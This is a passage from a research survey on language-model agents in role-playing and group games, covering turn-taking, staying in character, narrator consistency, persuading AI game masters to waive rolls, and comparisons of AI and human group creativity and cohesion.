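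Even with both rules, agents sometimes dodged a question. When Takeshi brings up Erika's lipstick, Yukiko, whose character sheet includes an instruction to keep the lipstick secret, changes the subject to a ring. That may have been good play, or GPT-4o may have failed to follow the conversation. The scores don't measure whether conversations like these help to catch a murderer, because the researchers ran only the discussion phase and didn't have the players make an accusation.

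### Measuring who gets to talk

Entropy gives a single number for how evenly a group shares its turns. If pᵢ is player i's share, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four players with 25% each have an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four people. If one player has 70% and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of speakers, which is easier to interpret. The balanced group has 4 effective speakers, and the unbalanced one has about 2.6.

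Nonomura and Mori print one sample transcript for each condition. The entropy of the distribution of turns among players is 1.97 bits for equal turns, 1.16 for self-selection and 1.76 for the system with both rules. Equal turns fall just short of the maximum of 2 bits because ten turns don't divide evenly among four players. Self-selection has the lowest entropy and the lowest average score from the raters, but equal turns, the most balanced condition, doesn't have the highest score.

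The transcripts suggest why. With equal turns, Masato, Kozue and Yukiko each ask Takeshi a question before he can answer any. With both rules, Kozue uses half the turns to ask questions, and the others use the rest mostly to answer them. Kozue gets more turns by acting as the investigator, which somebody in the group probably needs to do.

Equal shares of the talking would often be poor play in a dungeon. A rogue who has just scouted the next room should do most of the talking about it, and a wizard who was asleep at the time has little to add. If the rogue did 70% of the talking and the wizard 10%, swapping their shares would leave the entropy unchanged. Entropy is more useful over a whole session, where a low figure may mean that one player has been left out. Researchers should combine it with a check on whether players share information in time, such as whether a rogue who saw a tripwire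 warned the fighter before the fighter opened the door.

### Choosing when to send a message

Unlike the murder-mystery software, a live group chat doesn't wait for each agent to finish. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) placed an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B in games of Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players and everyone votes each day to expel a suspect. They ran 21 games with 64 people, who played an average of about two games each. Every game had seven to twelve players, including the agent. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one.

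The agent repeats a cycle in which it decides whether to speak before it composes anything:

1. A scheduling prompt shows the model the chat and the current time, and asks whether to send a message or wait.
2. The wording depends on how much the agent has already said. If there are n players and its share of the messages is below 1/n, the prompt encourages it to speak. Above 1/n, the prompt tells it to let others have their turn.
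3. If the answer is to send, a second prompt has the model write the message.
4. The agent waits one second per word, to imitate typing, and then posts the message even if the conversation has moved on.

In one sample chat, an agent called Jackie had sent two of the 11 messages, or 18%. Seven players had spoken, so if they were the whole group, Jackie's target was 14% and its next prompt would include an instruction to hold back. In one message, Jackie said it didn't know its thoughts yet, and a player teased it for still thinking when the game had only just begun. The scheduler had apparently triggered a message before the model had anything to contribute.

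Eckhaus and colleagues found that the agent's timing closely resembled that of the human players, with slightly less variation. It sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime phase, compared with 4.54 for a human, largely because the prompts steer it towards an equal share. Its messages were much longer, however, averaging 10.7 words against 4.2. In a game with seven people, an agent with these averages would send about an eighth of the messages but write about a quarter of the words. An entropy calculated from message counts would therefore overstate how evenly the group shared the conversation.

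The agent won at rates similar to the human players', both as a member of the mafia and as an ordinary bystander. The comparison is rough because there were only 21 games. Even if the agent had played the same role every time, a 50% win rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Players also win as a team, so a weak player can win with the help of teammates.

After each game, players guessed which participant was the agent, and 59.6% of their guesses were correct. Random guesses among about seven other players would have been right only 15% of the time, yet Eckhaus and colleagues present the result as evidence that the agent blended in. Its timing probably didn't give it away. Players rated its timing higher (3.19 out of 5) than its overall resemblance to a human (2.63), and a simple classifier could separate its messages from human ones almost perfectly by their content.

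The player who talked most during the day was especially likely to be voted out. Talking a lot may look suspicious, but players already under suspicion also have more reason to talk, so the pattern doesn't show that speaking less would have saved them.

### Thinking of something to say first

Eckhaus and colleagues suggested reversing the order, so that the model drafts a message and then decides whether to send it. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, did something similar for Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Their agent generates several private thoughts and scores each from 1 to 5 on how worthwhile it would be to say. It needs a score of 4.0 to join in when nobody in particular is due to speak, and 4.3 to interrupt when someone else is due to answer. It always speaks if another player has addressed it.

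Ten people watched replays of 60 games, half played by this system and half by a simpler one that spoke at random 30% of the time when the floor was open. The new system had higher average ratings on all six questions about the conversation, including whether the timing was appropriate (3.9 against 3.3 out of 7), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four viewers preferred the simpler system, three preferred the new one and three rated them equal.

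The most common complaint about the new system was that players ignored direct questions, which its rule about being addressed was meant to prevent. Tanaka and colleagues think the agents were too slow. Each decision took five model calls, compared with two in the simpler system, so the moment to answer could pass before the agent was ready.

In other settings too, agents often fail to speak when they should. *When2Speak* (2026) tested four open models trained to join group discussions. When the models had to both decide whether to speak and write the reply, even the best missed 74% of the turns on which it should have spoken, while all four spoke out of turn less than 1% of the time. *Speak for Me* (2026) identifies "silent abstention" as the dominant failure of agents in meetings. In a role-playing game, a silent agent would be worse for the party than a talkative one if it were the only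 member to have seen a tripwire.

### Knowing how the characters are related

Language models predicted who would speak next in recorded meetings better than people did, but were worse at working out whom a remark was meant for (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*). Characters in a game often address each other as "captain" or "sister", so a model may need to know their relationships to follow the conversation.

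*Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (Jin, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on television scripts. The researchers gave four models the dialogue up to a certain line, assigned each model the part of one participant at a time, and asked whether that participant could plausibly speak next. They did this with and without a list of relationships, such as parent and child. The table gives the results for the Chinese scripts, the larger of two collections.

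| Model | "Yes" for the actual next speaker | "Yes" for other participants | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 81% → 85% | 70% → 66% | 10 → 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% → 76% | 56% → 63% | 12 → 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% → 91% | 79% → 81% | 9 → 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% → 35% | 41% → 31% | 4 → 4 |

The gap, calculated from unrounded rates, is a better measure than the share of actual speakers recognised, because a model can raise that share simply by answering "yes" more often. The relationships clearly helped GPT-5 mini. They mostly made Qwen3-32B answer "yes" more often, and Llama 3.1 8B less often, regardless of who actually spoke. In the English scripts, the gap grew for all four models, but gpt-oss-120b still answered "yes" for almost everybody.

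These judgements would not be enough to run a conversation. If four characters acted on GPT-5 mini's answers, the right speaker and two others would each decide whether to speak after every remark, and on average about 2.2 of them (0.85 + 2 × 0.66) would start talking. The average is also about 2.2 without the relationships. Several people can plausibly speak next, so the extra answers aren't necessarily wrong, but the group would still need a way to choose who speaks.

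### What applies to a dungeon party

Television scripts aren't games, and Mafia and Werewolf aren't role-playing games in the strict sense. Their players have secret roles but can't attempt whatever they like in a world that a referee describes, and votes largely decide what happens. Murder mystery is closer to a role-playing game because it has character sheets and a game master. Nonomura and Mori call it a tabletop role-playing game, but their experiment left out the searches for evidence and had no dice.

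In any party, agents need to answer direct questions, and an agent with something useful to say may miss its chance to speak. The reasons for staying silent depend on the game. Yukiko had a secret to protect, and a talkative Mafia player may attract votes. But a party exploring a dungeon usually gains when its members share what they know, so an agent tuned to survive a game of Mafia would probably be too quiet in a dungeon.

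## Tests of whether agents keep to their roles and the rules

Yukiko's dodge in the murder mystery was unhelpful to the other players but may have been true to her character. Staying in character can mean at least four things, so whether an agent has done it depends on which meaning is used.

Suppose a party has to get through a locked door, and the game master has said that the guard has the only key (a situation borrowed from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*). One member, Sable, is a sarcastic thief who works only for money. She was outside with the horses when the others learned that the guard's name is Orlen. Sable's agent has her say, "Keep your coins, darlings. Old Orlen won't miss this," and unlock the door with a key from her pocket.

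1. Her voice is right. The line sounds like a sarcastic thief.
2. Her motives are wrong, because she turns down money.
3. She breaks the limits of her knowledge by using a name she never heard.
4. She breaks an established fact, because the key is on the guard. She could have tried to steal it, broken down the door, or lied about having a key, and the rules would probably have called for a roll.

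A judge who reads for style, as with the acting score in the combat simulations, could give this line high marks. A rules engine would detect that the character doesn't have the key if it tracked who was carrying what. A researcher would need a record of what each character had heard to detect that the character shouldn't know the name.

### Working out a character from its behaviour

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, gave agents characters, recorded what they did in a dungeon, and trained classifiers to identify the characters from those records. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and each explored alone rather than in a party.

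Each agent had one of the nine alignments in Dungeons & Dragons, which combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). It also had one of four motives (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed), for a total of 36 profiles. In the final version of the experiment, the dungeon had 100 rooms. Of these, 81% contained a dilemma, such as an officer offering power to anyone who helps him exploit travellers. Another 15% contained an item to take or leave, such as a heavy golden idol, which should tempt an agent that wants wealth but put off one that wants speed. Before acting, the agent asked one question about the room.

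After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 runs with 1.2 million recorded steps. Their classifiers identified the motive 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They identified the alignment only 34% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

Motives were easier to recognise than alignments because they lead to different actions. An agent that wants wealth takes the idol, while an agent in a hurry leaves it. But a character might free a prisoner out of kindness, because the law requires it, or to keep the world in balance, and the record would look the same. Cruelty has fewer explanations, which may be why the classifier recognised chaotic evil agents 59% of the time and lawful neutral ones only 23%.

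The prompts probably widened the gap. They briefly defined each motive, and most of the definitions covered how to treat items (for wealth, "If it has value, you must have it"). For the alignment, they only referred to a 1989 rulebook. The classifiers could also read the agents' questions, and asking what a scepter is worth makes a wealth motive fairly obvious.

The 34% does not measure role adherence, because a lawful good character and a lawful neutral one can both free the prisoner while staying in role, even though an observer could not tell them apart. The study also cannot show how often agents abandoned their roles, because Starace and Soule kept only runs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the profile.

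That score was also sometimes too high. In one of Starace and Soule's examples, a warden offers a chaotic evil agent power over helpless prisoners, and the agent reports the abuse to higher authorities, yet the action scored 0.9. They found this kind of protective behaviour throughout their data and think it probably comes from the model's safety training.

The classifiers were much less accurate on runs by three other models, at about 60% for motives and between 11% and 22% for alignments. Llama 3.3 70B's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model, and the alignment classifier labelled 99% of Llama's runs lawful good. Yet a model judge rated Llama's role-playing among the best, based on only 12 examples. The classifiers had apparently learned how the original model writes as well as how its characters behave, so a researcher couldn't use them to check the roles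 in a party that uses a different model.

### Keeping to established facts

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tests the narrator, who does a game master's job, and not the members of a party. Its 100 stories come from film synopses. Each has a list of starting facts, a sequence of plot steps, and a set of rules for the plot, such as that the hero's capture must come before the escape. A turn works like this:

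1. An agent playing one character writes an action. It sees only what the character has seen, but its prompt makes it a difficult player who skips ahead, accuses people without evidence and tests limits.
2. The narrator, which is the model under test, writes what happens.
3. A checker running on Gemini 2.5 Flash looks for three kinds of conflict: the reply contradicts a fact, breaks a plot rule or ignores what the player did.
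4. If the checker finds a conflict, it looks again. A confirmed conflict ends the run.
5. Otherwise the checker adds new facts, crosses out old ones and updates the plot's progress. The run can last up to 100 turns.

The six narrators date from 2024 to early 2026, and each played all 100 stories. A run can end with more than one kind of conflict.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Contradicted a fact | Broke a plot rule | Ignored the player |
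|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 10% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 11% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

Only 21 of the 600 runs (3.5%) reached turn 100 without a conflict. GPT-5.2 got through turn 20 without one in 42% of its runs. If the risk were the same on every turn, that would mean a risk of about 4.2% per turn and an average run of 23 turns. Its runs averaged 33 turns, so those that got through the early turns tended to last, probably because some stories were much easier than others.

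Survival is a flawed measure, though, because a narrator can survive by letting nothing happen. GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but completed less of the plot. In the *Iron Man* story, it lasted 73 turns and completed one of the 13 plot steps. A person who narrated the same story for a difficult player completed all 13 in 19 turns without a conflict. This is only one person and one film, but it shows the task is possible.

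The paper attributes the contradictions partly to models having to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation, but the narrator's prompt included the current facts. In the *Alien* story, those facts placed Dallas on the bridge, yet the narrator wrote that he was standing in a doorway and not on the bridge, without explaining how he got there. As in the combat simulations, a model can fail to use correct information it has.

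The prompt may also have caused some of the failures. It made advancing the plot the narrator's highest priority, above doing what the player asked, but the checker penalised narrators that ignored the player.

Several failures involved the limits of a character's knowledge. In the *Toy Story* run, the narrator mentions that there is no sign of Buzz Lightyear before Woody has heard of him. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones complains about snakes well before the scene that reveals his fear of them. The narrator's prompt contained the plot, and the films were very likely in the models' training data. An agent playing a party member could make the same kind of mistake if its model was trained on the published adventure.

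With a cooperative player instead of a difficult one, GPT-4o mini's average run roughly doubled, from 22 turns to 46, but 56% of runs still ended with a contradicted fact, compared with 60% before. (These runs used a different checker, GPT-5.4 mini.) A memory system that summarised earlier events reduced the share of runs with broken plot rules from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. The summaries seem to have lost the details of what the player had done. In a party of four, the narrator would have to account for four players' actions each time.

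The checker itself looks fairly reliable. When people reviewed its results for 100 GPT-4o mini runs, they disputed only four, all of them borderline.

### Talking the referee out of a roll

A player can also get past a rule by persuading the game master to waive it. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), which first appeared as *Seduced by the Narrative*, Chen, Shen and colleagues tested whether language models give in to such persuasion. The rules of Call of Cthulhu, a horror game, require a die roll when an action is risky. The 22 models read the true state of a scene and a player's description of an action, then decided whether the player had to roll.

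In three other runs, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the 5,376 cases. The player's wording came in four styles. In an invented example of a leap across a chasm, the plain version might be "I jump to the far ledge," and the pseudo-logical version "My stride is longer than the gap, so biomechanically I can't fall." In the other two styles, the player minimises the danger or speaks with authority.

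The models wrongly waived the roll in 3.6% of cases with plain wording, 6.8% when the player played down the danger, 9.6% when the player spoke with authority and 17.1% when the player used pseudo-logic. GPT-5.4 did so in 8% of cases with plain wording and 43% with pseudo-logic, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in only 3% with pseudo-logic. The models almost never made the opposite mistake of demanding a roll for something routine or impossible (0.08%).

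The failure rates depend heavily on which model wrote the cases. Models failed on 17% of the cases written by Gemini and 2% of those written by GPT-5.4, and Gemini's were harder even when worded plainly. The comparison between styles is more reliable, because each writer produced cases in all four. Some of the lenient rulings might also be defensible, because human game masters often reward a good plan with an easier roll or none at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are open to interpretation.

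Each case is one ruling by one model, with no party and no later turns. But lenient rulings would affect a party, because they remove a reason to cooperate. In the hidden compartment example, the companion helps because the other character is the better searcher and the roll is likely to fail. If a clever speech replaces the roll, neither the searcher's bonus nor the companion's help matters.

### Trouble with selfish characters

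Models are also not very good at playing selfish characters such as Sable, whose character sheet describes someone who might well keep the last healing potion for herself. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models, mostly from 2025, play 800 characters in scenes from fiction. A model judge started from 5 points and deducted points for each inconsistency with the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. The score fell most between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, and much less between selfish ones and villains.

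Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "loyal" had the highest average penalty of the ten most common traits at all four moral levels, higher than "manipulative" or "cruel". That result matters for tabletop games because a party depends far more on loyal characters than on convincing villains.

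Models sometimes make bad characters more openly hostile rather than nicer. In one scene, two ancient schemers are supposed to test each other with charm and deception, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. A model that played Sable this way would be a bad companion and would also play her badly, since Sable would want her companions to trust her.

Yi and colleagues didn't give their characters a shared task. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents talking to each other in pairs with different interests, such as a hotel and a customer. In more than 2,500 conversations, agents sometimes took on their partner's role. For example, one customer's agent began speaking like the hotel and put together a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The rate of such role switches ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, and they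 typically occurred after seven or more turns. Explicitly telling agents whose interests they represented reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

About 93% of the conversations still ended in a completed deal, so counting deals would have missed the problem. Counting acts of cooperation in a party could be misleading. If Sable's agent starts acting like a generous paladin after ten turns, Sable will share more, and the party's cooperation score will rise because an agent stopped keeping to its role.

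### Faithful role-playing or poor teamwork

Some role-playing tests count a ruthless answer as correct. An item in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) casts the model as a detective who plants evidence to win cases. Another character asks whether the detective wants to risk convicting an innocent man, and the expected answer is yes. In a dungeon game, Sable might similarly keep the potion while the cleric bleeds to death. Her low cooperation score could mean that the agent played her well, or that it failed to track the cleric's condition.

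To tell these apart, a researcher can keep the task the same and change only the character. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Why Are We Moral?*, which simulated a hunter-gatherer society. All the agents had the same rules, but some cared only about themselves, and others cared about their relatives, about those who reciprocated, or about everyone. Over 20 runs, selfishness was a poor strategy for survival, partly because selfish agents turned on each other. The researchers study what happens to the population and don't treat an individual's selfish act as a finding, since the prompt asked for selfishness.

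To run the experiment on a party, a researcher could start from a saved game in which the cleric has just fallen and Sable holds the only potion. The researcher would run Sable's decision 100 times with each of three personalities, keeping her abilities, the map and the other characters the same. These numbers are invented.

| Sable's agent | Gives the potion when devoted to her companions | With no personality described | When selfish |
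|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 85 | 15 |
| Model B | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| Model C | 48 | 50 | 44 |

Model A can cooperate and follows the character sheet. Model B cooperates whatever the sheet contains, so it helps its teammates reliably but plays selfish characters poorly. Model C helps about half the time with every personality, so its low score with the selfish one does not reflect good role-playing. Its drop from 48 to 44 is well within chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. An experimenter who tested only the selfish personality would conclude that Model A was the worst teammate of the three.

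The wording of the selfish personality matters. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026), a study of how models generate characters, includes the moral position of supporting the group when that brings an advantage and leaving when it doesn't. A character who holds that position should still help when she benefits, so the researcher could add a version in which only the cleric can lift a curse on Sable. A selfish Sable should now hand over the potion, and an agent that still refuses is playing her as hostile rather than selfish. The same method works for recklessness. If a warrior charges ahead just as often when the character sheet describes a cautious veteran, the role isn't causing the charging.

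These saved moments test only one agent's choice, so testing the group would take whole games with the same three versions of Sable. The games should run well past ten turns, since agents may slip out of their roles late. The other players' agents wouldn't see Sable's character sheet and would have to learn what she is like from her actions. After she refuses once, they might bargain with her or start carrying their own potions. If they did, the party would be coordinating around a selfish member, and counting Sable's gifts would not measure that.

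## Comparisons of AI groups with human groups

If Sable's companions start bargaining with her, a researcher needs human groups for comparison to tell whether any party would do the same or the behaviour is peculiar to language models. Anna Stephenson, Andrew Zhu, Chris Callison-Burch and Jan Kulveit made such a comparison in 2025 and presented it under two titles, *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* and *Personas in Groups*. The programme of NeurIPS's *First Workshop on LLM Persona Modeling* lists all four.

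### Seven games played again

The team first analysed 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons to get a baseline for how groups of people behave. (The abstracts don't give the source of these games. The forum collection that Callison-Burch and colleagues published in 2022 has 896.) The team then had language models replay seven of the games with the same characters, opening scenario and turn order. The groups had five to seven players and the games ran for 69 to 502 turns, so even the shortest was much longer than the ten-turn murder mysteries.

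The AI groups were less creative and more cohesive than the human groups on measures calculated from the text. The researchers tried several ways of prompting the agents, and simple personas did not make the AI games match the human ones. The two abstracts describe the results as preliminary and don't report the size of the differences, define the measures or name the models.

Seven games is a small sample, but pairing each one with a human game makes it more useful. If AI and human groups were equally cohesive, the AI group would score higher on cohesion in all seven pairs only once in 128 tries, and in six or more about once in 16. So the finding could be solid if the AI group scored higher in all seven pairs, but rather weak if it did so in only five or six.

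The copied turn order fits the conversation less and less as the replay diverges from the original. Suppose a human cleric posted right after the thief because the thief had asked for healing. In the replay, the cleric's agent gets the same turn, even though the thief's agent may have just asked the ranger about a map. An agent that has to speak when it has nothing to add will probably say something bland, which could account for some of the lost creativity.

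### Similar words as a sign of cohesion

Researchers can ask human players how close-knit their group is. *Guiding the Game*, for example, surveyed Dungeons & Dragons groups to study how cohesion and creativity are related. An agent's answer would be hard to interpret, so studies of agents tend to rely on what the players wrote. They commonly measure how similar the players' lines are, on the theory that people who share a plan talk about the same things.

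In a simple version, the similarity of two lines is the number of content words they share, divided by √(a × b), where a and b are the numbers of content words in the two lines. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a bridge crosses an underground lake, and the first player says, "I test the bridge with my spear." That line has three content words (test, bridge, spear). Here are three possible replies.

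| Second player's line | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "I test the bridge with my sword." | test, bridge | 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67 |
| "I hold the rope while you test the bridge." | test, bridge | 2/√(3 × 4) = 0.58 |
| "I watch the far bank for archers." | none | 0 |

The player who duplicates a companion's work gets the highest score, while the player watching for archers scores zero, despite probably being the most useful of the three.

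Current methods usually replace word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. "I check the planks" would then count as close to "I test the bridge". This handles synonyms, but two characters doing the same job will still tend to get more similar embeddings than two who have divided the work. A party could also score high because its members have convinced each other of something false, such as the presence of darkspawn.

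Creativity is just as hard to judge from a transcript. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), a study of people and models co-writing stories, measures the novelty of each turn by how surprising it is in context. Human turns averaged −1.42 and model turns −2.08. The scores are negative because context usually makes a turn easier to predict, and a score nearer zero means more surprise. The study also calculates resonance, which is high when later turns build on a surprising one, and people scored higher on that too. Resonance is close to what creativity means at a gaming table, where an idea matters only if the other players take it up. However, a person writing with a model usually expects to steer the story, so the model may have scored low because it was following the person's lead.

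If Stephenson and colleagues measured creativity in a similar way, their two findings may overlap. A turn that reuses earlier material is less surprising and more similar to the turns around it, so repetition alone would lower the creativity score and raise the cohesion score. Researchers could separate the two effects by having people read the transcripts and rate how inventive the characters' plans were, regardless of the wording.

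### One group or one writer

Five agents running on the same model write in much the same style, whereas five people at a table each have their own. The agents' lines may therefore be similar even if no agent has read the others'.

Maisto (2025), in *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, generated eight sessions with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One copy was the game master, and three others played Grog, Pike and Vax, characters from *Critical Role*. The game master named the innkeeper Grimbold in two sessions and the blacksmith Grimbold in two others. All four Grimbolds warned the party of danger. The sessions used the same adventure summary, but it didn't name these characters, and each session was generated separately, so no Grimbold could have been copied from another. Maisto suspects that the name comes from online material, where "Grimbold Ironfist" is a stock character.

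To estimate how much of a group's similarity comes from style, a researcher can compare players who were in the same game with players who never met. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Groups | Similarity within a game | Similarity between games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| AI | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

If the real results looked like this, members of the human groups would have adapted to each other more than the AI agents did, even though the AI groups look more cohesive in the first column. Most of the similarity between the AI agents' lines is present even when the agents had no contact, and playing together adds only 0.07. People's lines are less similar to begin with and become more similar when they share a game.

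Stephenson and colleagues' design suits this test because the AI games have the same characters and openings as the human ones. Differences between adventures should therefore affect both the human and the AI results. Another approach would be to assign each character to a model from a different company and measure how far the cohesion score falls.

### Generated sessions, speech and books

Maisto mainly asked whether generated sessions read more like speech or writing. He compared his eight generated sessions with eight texts from each of four other categories: *Critical Role* transcripts, everyday conversations, academic discussions and fantasy novels such as *The Hobbit*. The generated sessions averaged about 10,700 tokens, and the *Critical Role* transcripts about 31,200.

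The generated sessions didn't fit anywhere on the spectrum from speech to writing. They had many repetitions and few logical connectives such as "because" and "therefore". On Maisto's measure of cohesion, they scored 0.007, compared with 0.046 for the novels and 0.105 for *Critical Role*.

Cohesion has a different meaning here than in Stephenson and colleagues' study, so the two results are not directly comparable, although they look like opposites. Linguists use the word for ties between sentences, while researchers who study groups use it for ties between people. A party whose members all say "I ready my weapon" would score as close-knit on the similarity measure, even though nothing connects one sentence to the next.

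The lack of connectives may still matter for cooperation. A character who says "I'll go first because I can see in the dark" gives companions a reason they can weigh and dispute. However, Maisto's settings may have discouraged such explanations by limiting Vax's agent to 50 tokens per turn and Grog's and Pike's agents to 100 each.

Some of the repetition could also come from the model's short context window. This version of Llama could process only 8,192 tokens at a time, and seven of the eight sessions were longer than that, so by the end of a session the game master may have had no access to its beginning. *Critical Role*'s players are also professional actors who have known each other for years, which makes them a high standard for any group.

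Although the sessions were repetitive in some respects, their plots varied a good deal even when the adventure was the same. The important objects, which included a crystal, a tapestry, a talking statue and a magic stone, also varied more than the innkeepers did.

### AI teams that were more creative

Outside role-playing, AI groups have been much more creative than human groups. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of three or six members problems such as reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, and coping with a "sorry pandemic". They collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 from AI teams. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had produced them, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

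| | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teams | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.297 |
| Human teams | 0.309 | 0.569 | 0.151 |

The difference in creativity was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. It came almost entirely from novelty, since the two kinds of team were about equally good at finding useful ideas.

Most of the advantage over human teams didn't depend on teamwork. A single agent running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored 0.253, and the best kind of GPT-4.1 team scored 0.298. The single agent's lead over the human teams was about 70% as large as that team's. GPT-4.1 teams that proposed and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, which was lower than the single agent. The scores of teams running on the reasoning model o3 depended much less on how the discussion was organised.

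A model could win at this task and lose at Dungeons & Dragons for several reasons. Each team in Hu and colleagues' study had to produce one good idea, and raters judged that idea on its own. If 50 AI teams had proposed the same plastic-eating fungus, each copy could have earned a high score for novelty. A measure that compares texts with each other would penalise the repetition, as it would with Grimbold.

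A game also limits what counts as a good idea. In one of the highly rated discussions of plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain, biotechnology and finally living organisms. Players who changed the subject that freely in a dungeon would soon lose their shared setting, as the Bristol agents did when one of them was at the seaside. Players have to surprise each other while staying consistent with everything that has already happened, for hundreds of turns.

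The human groups also differed. Dungeons & Dragons players have usually chosen the hobby and care about their characters, whereas people who join a problem-solving experiment may have little interest in employee turnover. Stephenson and colleagues' abstracts don't name their models, so weaker models in the replayed games could explain some of the disagreement.

On one point the studies fit together. Hu and colleagues traced each discussion through a series of embeddings and found that teams of both kinds had better ideas when they ranged widely instead of staying on one theme. This is what one would expect if too much cohesion holds back creativity. But smooth transitions from one turn to the next went with better ideas only in the human teams. In the AI teams they made no difference. The same similarity score may therefore be a good sign in one group and meaningless in the other. (These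 are correlations, and the shape of the discussion alone explained only 9% of the variation in creativity for AI teams and 12% for human ones.)

Personas didn't help here either. GPT-4.1 teams whose members had different personas scored 0.267, and teams without personas scored 0.269. The personas made ideas more useful but less novel. Simple personas also failed to produce human-like variety in the replayed games, although a one-line persona gives much less detail than a full character sheet.

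### Adjusting to feedback without talking

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested groups of language models whose members couldn't talk to each other. They played the game in which everyone's guesses must add up to a hidden number. They had 15 rounds to get it right, and after each round they learned either how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. The researchers compared the models with people who had played in an experiment published in 2011, matching the hidden numbers and the group sizes.

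The table shows the average number of rounds for groups of four to seven, about the size of a party, when the models reasoned step by step. It covers only five groups of each kind. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Players | Told how far off they were | Told only "too high" or "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus | 8.4 | 10.5 |
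| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.6 | 10.0 |

Some of the AI groups did at least as well as the people. The clearest difference is that people solved the game faster when they knew the size of the error, while the Gemini and Llama groups took longer. Presumably each agent in those groups tried to correct too much of the error, so the group overshot.

Maini and colleagues measured overcorrection as the slope of a group's correction against its error, where −1 is a perfect correction. The human groups averaged −0.77 and the AI groups −1.39. If a total was 20 too high, a typical human group's next total would be about 5 too high and a typical AI group's about 8 too low. At those rates both would settle within a few rounds, so the average overcorrection can't be the whole problem.

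The rest probably comes from agents that never stop changing their guesses. As a human group got close to the number, more of its members stopped changing theirs. In groups of four to seven that knew the size of the error, 12% of people kept the same guess for an entire game, and in the largest groups 19% did. No AI agent did so in any condition. A player who keeps the same guess makes the problem easier for the others, who have one less changing guess to allow for. The people also improved with practice, while the models showed little or no learning from one game to the next. Maini and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep the same guess more often.

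Similarity between agents can make a transcript cohesive and also make the group unstable. Similar agents will describe a bridge in similar words, but they will also react to an error in the same way at the same time. The human players in the number game differed more, with some adjusting while others waited.

A party in a dungeon can avoid much of this by talking. One sentence can settle that the ranger will attack the archer while everyone else stays put. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups shared a supply of apples and trees and had to cope with disruptions. Communication noticeably helped the AI groups but made little difference to the human groups, which preserved more of the apples and trees with or without it.

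Similar agents don't always agree. In *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (2025), agents tried to settle on common hashtags for news stories, including one about the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They converged only partly and often agreed less than human groups did. If cohesion had been measured by shared choices, the human groups would have ranked higher, the reverse of the result for Dungeons & Dragons.

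### The same average from different individuals

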